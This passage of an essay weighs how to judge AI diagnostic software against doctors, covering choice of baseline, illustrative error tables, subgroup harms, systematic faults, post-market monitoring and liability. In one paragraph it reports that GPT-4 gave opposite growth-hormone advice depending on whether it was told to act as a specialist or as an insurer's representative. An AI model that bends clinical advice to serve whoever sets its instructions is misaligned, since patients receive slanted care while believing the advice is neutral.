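He describes two men of 68, Marcus and Tomás, with the same slow-growing prostate cancer. They would count as the same case in a test of diagnostic accuracy. Each can have surgery or radiation now, with a risk of incontinence and sexual problems, or have regular tests and treat the cancer only if it grows. The trial behind his figures randomly assigned 1,643 men with early prostate cancer to monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. Fewer than 3 in 100 died of the cancer within 15 years, with little difference between the groups, but the cancer was about twice as likely to spread in the men assigned to monitoring.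 Marcus, who is otherwise healthy, chooses treatment because he can't bear to leave a cancer untreated. Tomás has advanced heart failure, a more immediate threat, and has seen a friend suffer from radiation. His doctor, who has treated him for years, recommends waiting.

Software's advice can depend on whose interests it serves. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) describes Kohane's example of a short boy with low levels of growth hormone and no clear cause. GPT-4 recommended treatment when a researcher asked it to respond as a children's hormone specialist, but gave scientific reasons for refusing treatment when asked to respond as a health insurer's representative. Whoever writes the software's instructions could therefore change a patient's treatment without making the diagnosis less accurate. Doctors have employers and financial incentives too, but a patient can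 at least ask them about these.

Parsons illustrates his claim with the two men but doesn't measure whether doctors weigh such choices better than software. AI has done well at some kinds of management. In a 2023 randomised trial described by Medical Economics, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under ordinary care. Software could also ask Marcus how he feels about waiting. Parsons compares software with a doctor who has known Tomás for years, but MacDonald and millions of others don't have a doctor like that.

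However, Marcus's decision, unlike insulin treatment, has no target that a blood test can measure. Brodeur and colleagues' management test doesn't settle the matter, because it rewarded long lists of options and Marcus needs help choosing between two. Bean and colleagues' results support Parsons more directly, since the LLMs they tested were much better at naming a relevant condition than at choosing the right level of care. Even so, nobody seems to have tested doctors and AI on choices like Marcus's.

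Researchers could avoid some of this argument by measuring what happens to patients. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji replies to Emanuel and colleagues that hospitals have spent decades improving things that are easy to measure, sometimes without making patients healthier. He cites the trial in Kenyan clinics, where AI improved the written diagnoses but, he says, did not affect treatment failure. His claim is too strong, since the results were also compatible with a useful benefit, but the trial does show why a better diagnosis score isn't enough to establish better care.

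### An average doctor, the best doctor or none

The best baseline depends on what would happen to the patient without the software. Suppose software misdiagnoses 40 of every 1,000 patients, an average doctor 50 and an excellent specialist 20. People who would otherwise see the average doctor are better off with the software, but those who could see the specialist are worse off. For someone who would wait two years to see a doctor, the software should be compared with what the disease would do in the meantime, which may be very little for mild acne but a great deal for a lump in the breast.

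Australian skin specialists seem to reason this way. Partridge, Janda and colleagues (2025) surveyed them for *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*. When AI supports a dermatologist's own diagnosis, 52 percent said it should be at least as accurate as the best dermatologist. Only 38 percent said the same for AI used by health workers without specialist training to screen for melanoma. The survey had 122 responses, from 16 percent of those invited, so the percentages are rough.

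The FDA's "median clinician" is a reasonable minimum for allowing a product onto the market, but a poor guide for an individual hospital. About half of clinicians do better than the median, so a hospital with unusually good doctors could get worse results by replacing them with authorized software. It should also compare the software with its own doctors.

### Twenty-five patients gain and fifteen lose

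Suppose a health service replaces doctors with software for one kind of diagnosis, and errors fall from 50 to 40 per 1,000 patients. Of those 40 errors, 15 affect people whom the doctors would have diagnosed correctly:

| Per 1,000 patients | Software right | Software wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors right | 935 | 15 | 950 |
| Doctors wrong | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Total | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |

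Using the software instead of doctors results in ten fewer errors, but it changes the outcome for 40 people, of whom 25 gain a correct diagnosis and 15 lose one. Lenskjold and colleagues ask whether people would tolerate AI that made errors as often as doctors but made different ones. Here the software makes fewer errors, which is easier to defend, but the 15 can still complain that a doctor would have diagnosed them correctly.

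If the health service keeps its doctors, they will misdiagnose 25 other people whom the software would have diagnosed correctly. These patients have the same grounds for complaint, but they are harder to notice because nobody will find out that the software would have been right. Familiarity doesn't make errors more acceptable. If nobody can tell in advance who will be in which group, switching to the software lowers every patient's risk of misdiagnosis from 5 to 4 percent, which gives each of them a reason to prefer it.

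This argument assumes that the errors are equally serious. If the 25 corrected errors involve mild rashes and the 15 new ones involve heart attacks, the change probably does more harm than good. It does so whenever a new error is, on average, more than 25/15, or about 1.7, times as harmful as a corrected one. Researchers can compare the harm by grading how serious each miss is. In a Danish study of nearly 2,000 chest X-rays, described in Health Imaging's *AI rules out abnormal findings on chest X-rays, significantly reducing workloads*, a radiologist graded misses as critical, clinically significant or insignificant. When the AI was set to catch more than 95.4 percent of abnormal X-rays, it made fewer critical misses than the original radiology reports.

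The argument also fails if the 15 have something in common. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 patients are over 80, and ten of the new errors fall on them:

| | Doctors' errors | Software's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 200 patients over 80 | 14 (7%) | 20 (10%) |
| 800 younger patients | 36 (4.5%) | 20 (2.5%) |
| All 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 40 (4%) |

Average results could improve while the oldest patients get worse care. Xing saw this danger in the study of 76 emergency patients, where o1 made too few errors to establish whether older people or those with unusual symptoms fared worse. Aldo Faisal, also writing for the Science Media Centre, doubts that we can learn much about a 78-year-old with a head injury in London from good results on cases from Boston. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that doctors have sometimes matched or beaten AI on patients with unusual features.

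Doctors also do worse with some groups, such as the confused patients in the Swiss hospitals, so the objection applies to them too. The remedy is to compare doctors and software group by group. In the invented example, the health service could use software for younger patients and doctors for those over 80. That would produce 34 errors (20 + 14), fewer than either would make alone. But a study of 1,000 patients would probably miss the problem, because the difference between 14 and 20 errors could easily be due to chance. Researchers would have to recruit many more older patients on purpose. The FDA's discussion paper lists performance in different groups among ten things to test, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an article by Innolitics, a company that helps developers get FDA authorization.

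### One fault, thousands of patients

Two of the Swedish women interviewed about mammography thought that a mistake by AI could be catastrophic because it would be systematic. They pointed out that a radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage.

Suppose an update makes a program miss a disease in one of every 1,000 patients, and clinics use it on 10,000 patients a day. It will miss the disease ten times a day until somebody notices. A doctor who missed it at the same rate and saw 20 patients a day would miss it about once every 50 days. Adding a second program may not solve the problem, since models from different companies often make the same errors.

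Once someone finds the fault, though, the company can correct it everywhere at once, whereas retraining 500 doctors with the same blind spot could take years. If the software's average error rate already includes such faults, they don't add to its total number of errors, but they do make errors arrive in clusters and make it more important to find each fault quickly.

The right comparison can be hard to find when a product depends on another company's LLM, which may change without the maker planning it. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the FDA expects the maker to evaluate the finished product and is asking how makers could detect and respond to such changes. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring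 afterwards.

Monitoring finds a fault only after it has affected patients. If clinicians in the example carefully checked a random 1 percent of cases, or 100 patients a day, they would come across the fault about once every ten days. By then, the program would have missed the disease in about 100 people. That may be acceptable for acne but not for heart attacks, so software for dangerous diseases needs more testing before sale and a gradual introduction.

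### Who answers for a mistake

A patient misdiagnosed by a doctor can ask for an explanation, complain to a licensing board or sue. When software makes the error, it may be unclear whether the maker, the hospital or the doctor who relied on it is to blame. RAPS reported that members of an FDA advisory panel disagreed in 2024 about whether manufacturers or the health systems using their products were responsible. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) describes liability for AI errors as still largely unaddressed. Both regulation and liability law assume that a person is supervising, according to a summary of Emanuel and colleagues' article by epocrates, a medical reference service.

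The American Medical Association insists that doctors must stay involved, and its chief executive, John Whyte, doubts that anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room. Having a doctor approve every diagnosis is the simplest way to give every patient someone to hold responsible, but the doctor can also overrule correct answers. In the example of 1,000 patients, suppose the doctor corrects 4 of the 15 diagnoses that only the software gets wrong, but overrules 10 of the 25 that only the software gets right. Errors then rise from 40 to 46.

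Lawmakers could instead require companies to pay for harm their diagnostic software causes, even if no one was careless. The maker of the eye-screening system LumineticsCore already accepts liability by contract, and Utah forbids Nolla Health from disclaiming liability. Under such a law, patients could get compensation without a doctor's signature, and companies would have a financial reason to look for faults. Companies would also have a reason to turn away the patients their software was most likely to misdiagnose, such as the people over 80 in the example, who would be safer only if they could find a doctor to see them.
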